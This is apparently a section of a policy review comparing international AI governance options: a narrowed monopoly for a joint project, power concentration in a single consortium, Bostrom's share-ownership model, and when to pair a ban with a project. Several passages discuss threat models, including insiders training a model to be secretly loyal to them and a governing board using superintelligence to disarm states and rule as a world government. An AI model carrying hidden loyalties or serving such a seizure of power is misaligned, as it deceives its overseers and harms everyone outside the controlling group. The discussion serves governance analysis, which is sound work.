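Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes narrowing the exemption to make it less objectionable. The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a FLOP limit and are also meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, chip design or something else potentially catastrophic, such as engineering a pathogen. Other companies could train large models for forecasting, negotiation or policy advice, and governments might subsidise them. These companies would risk losing their profits if they cheated, and there would be few enough of them for the project to put supervisors in each. Countries outside the project would share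 in the benefits and have less reason to start their own projects.

Industry would be much more likely to accept this version, but inspectors would again have to judge what a model was for. The author compares the rule to the law on fraud, which works although no statute lists every kind of fraud. But courts can judge fraud after it happens, whereas a forbidden model might have done most of its damage by then. The author acknowledges that the rule might miss a dangerous ability, or that somebody might give a permitted model a forbidden one through further training. He would accept a little more of this risk in return for more helpful AI, but a drafter who believes that one violation could be fatal should not.

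### A single project and concentrated power

Even if the consortium is secure and competent, its owners might use it to rule everyone else. Forethought raises this objection in its note on a single Western project, and very tentatively thinks that this risk means merging the Western developers would do more harm than good.

When there are several developers, each has rivals who understand the technology well enough to notice misconduct and who would profit from exposing it. Each also has to sell its best models or lose customers. A sole developer can keep its best models for itself, which leaves the rest of the world weaker in comparison. It would also be closer to the government, because an American president can personally supervise one project but would struggle to supervise ten. A merger therefore leaves fewer independent centres of power.

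These conditions would help anyone planning a coup. A small group inside the project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outside experts would be able to discover it. A treaty can require the project to share its models and publish its risk assessments, but its owners could reverse that policy, and they would have no competitors pushing them to keep it. Forethought says it has seen no plan for a single project with safeguards that are nearly strong enough.

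Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this danger. Somebody has to decide whom an AGI obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board would then in effect be a world government, and could decide whether to give any of that power back. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast and how far AI improves, and on how concentrated its development is.

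A company is the least likely developer to get that far, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No domestic authority can do that to a government, though foreign states could still threaten war or cut off its chip supply. These threats are less likely to work against a consortium, as Forethought concedes, because its members may have the strongest armies and control the whole chip supply chain.

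Forethought's note on Western projects assumes that China continues as a competitor. A worldwide ban makes the problem worse because, if it works, it leaves no competitors anywhere. The consortium's members would also have inspectors in the world's data centres and perhaps the ability to switch off everyone else's chips. Broad membership makes the ban enforceable, but it also leaves hardly anyone outside who could resist the members if they abused their power.

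### Three replies to the objection

Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority of the votes but requires more than that for major decisions, including those about the model's constitution, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. As *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, allies would have real influence over only a few decisions, and the United States would run the project from day to day. This makes the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable in Washington, but it also leaves the United States in charge of recruitment, training runs and access to the computers, where somebody would plant a secret loyalty. By the time members voted on releasing the model, it would be too late to prevent this unless their own experts had been present throughout. The treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within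 five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but five years is a long time to wait if a superintelligence can take over in months.

Forethought's second safeguard is to limit membership to democracies. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and members who fear one another will insist on checks. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large, but almost a third is still worrying. Limiting the project to democracies also weakens another safeguard, because China, the country best placed to hold the United States to its promises, would be outside the project or in a minority.

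Forethought also argues that governance by a few democracies brings most of the possible gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending it to all 8 billion people multiplies that number by only 80. This may be a good way to think about the distant future, but it is unlikely to persuade Nigerians or Indonesians who want a say in who governs them.

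The third reply comes from Scher and colleagues, who expect that, if nothing changes, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Control by nine governments would be better. But Scher and colleagues use this argument to defend a halt, which it supports better because a halt gives nobody control of a superintelligence. Governments could still misuse the powers a halt gives them, so Scher and colleagues want those powers narrowly defined, open to scrutiny and shared between countries.

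The three replies show that a consortium is probably safer than an unregulated company or a purely American project, but they don't show that it would be safer than a ban alone, if the ban can last. Forethought's doubts also depend partly on its view that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power to prevent a catastrophe, but would have even less reason to let the consortium start training.

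Forethought suggests two ways to limit a central developer. It could do only the basic training and safety tests, then give several companies access to slightly weaker models, which they would adapt and sell. Or the leading developer could be required to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. At the 15-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, that would keep the rivals about ten months behind. This is a sensible protection against tyranny but a poor one against accidents or weapons, because every dangerous ability would reach several more companies within a year.

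### Selling shares instead of founding a laboratory

Governments can also share the profits and some of the control without running a joint project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival states could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% each. Some shares would carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and sales of the shares with more votes might be limited to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. The host government could halt a company's development work until it met the government's safety standards, but would promise not to nationalise the company.

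Bostrom thinks powerful people who own part of the company will defend its property rights, and that rivals who own part of it may be less desperate to race. He also argues that this form of ownership is fairer than it looks. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), he puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project controlled equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. By the same method, the nine founders of Forethought's project, with about 9% of the world's people, would score 0.91 if all their citizens had equal influence. By this crude measure, a consortium of rich democracies is about as unequal as the stock market, but the measure ignores what other countries would receive under Forethought's plan.

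Shares don't replace a ban, since Bostrom accepts that they wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. He notes that an international project would also have to deal with competing projects, and he considers his model compatible with international monitoring and enforcement of rules. In the version with a single company, governments might hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to chips. Bostrom compares ways of developing AGI in his paper but doesn't consider whether anyone should develop it.

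The most useful idea for a drafter is that voting shares can be a reward for accepting the rules. Shares in frontier developers would lose much of their value during a long halt, so they would be a weak inducement at the start. They might be worth more when the halt ended, if a company did the work instead of a consortium.

### Choosing between the ban, the project and both

A ban alone is better if governments can maintain it until the safety work is done and researchers can do that work with existing models. It is also better when time is short, because governments can write limits and send inspectors sooner than they can build a laboratory. The same is true if nobody has found a trustworthy way to share control of a superintelligence. For governments that aren't ready for a long ban, Forethought has sketched a small first step in which the United States would pause frontier development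 for a month once AI passed certain thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties, but the pause wouldn't create a new owner of AGI.

A joint project is worth adding to a ban if the risk it removes, by making the ban last longer or end more safely, is greater than the risk it adds. Suppose a ban on its own has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year and half of all collapses lead to disaster, so the risk of disaster is 2.5% a year. If the project's benefits persuade enough countries to stay in that the chance of collapse drops to 3%, the risk falls to 1.5%, and the project is worth having as long as accidents, theft and abuse of power inside it add less than one percentage point a year. But if methods leaked from the project also raise the share of collapses that lead to disaster to 70%, the risk falls only to 2.1%, and the project is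 worth having only if it adds less than 0.4 points. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a project can make the ban more stable and still leave the world less safe.

A joint project also makes sense if safety research can't continue without more capable models. In that case, the project should be secure before it trains anything, no member should be able to run it alone, and countries outside should receive enough to make their restraint worthwhile. Miotti wants governments to adopt the cap on computing power and MAGIC as parts of one programme. It seems wiser to agree on the consortium's charter along with the ban, but let the consortium begin frontier training only after a separate vote, held once its security and voting rules have been tested on smaller models.

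A joint project without a ban is preferable when it can achieve its purpose while outside developers keep competing. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues for such a project in Europe because nobody has yet made frontier AI safe and reliable, and the EU can't leave that problem to foreign companies or solve it through regulation alone. Brundage would also start without a ban, with a small coalition of companies and countries that grows over time. That could be enough if its members have a long lead and need only short pauses. Governments that can fund a laboratory but can't agree on a ban should probably have it study other developers' models, because training its own frontier models would add another competitor to the race.
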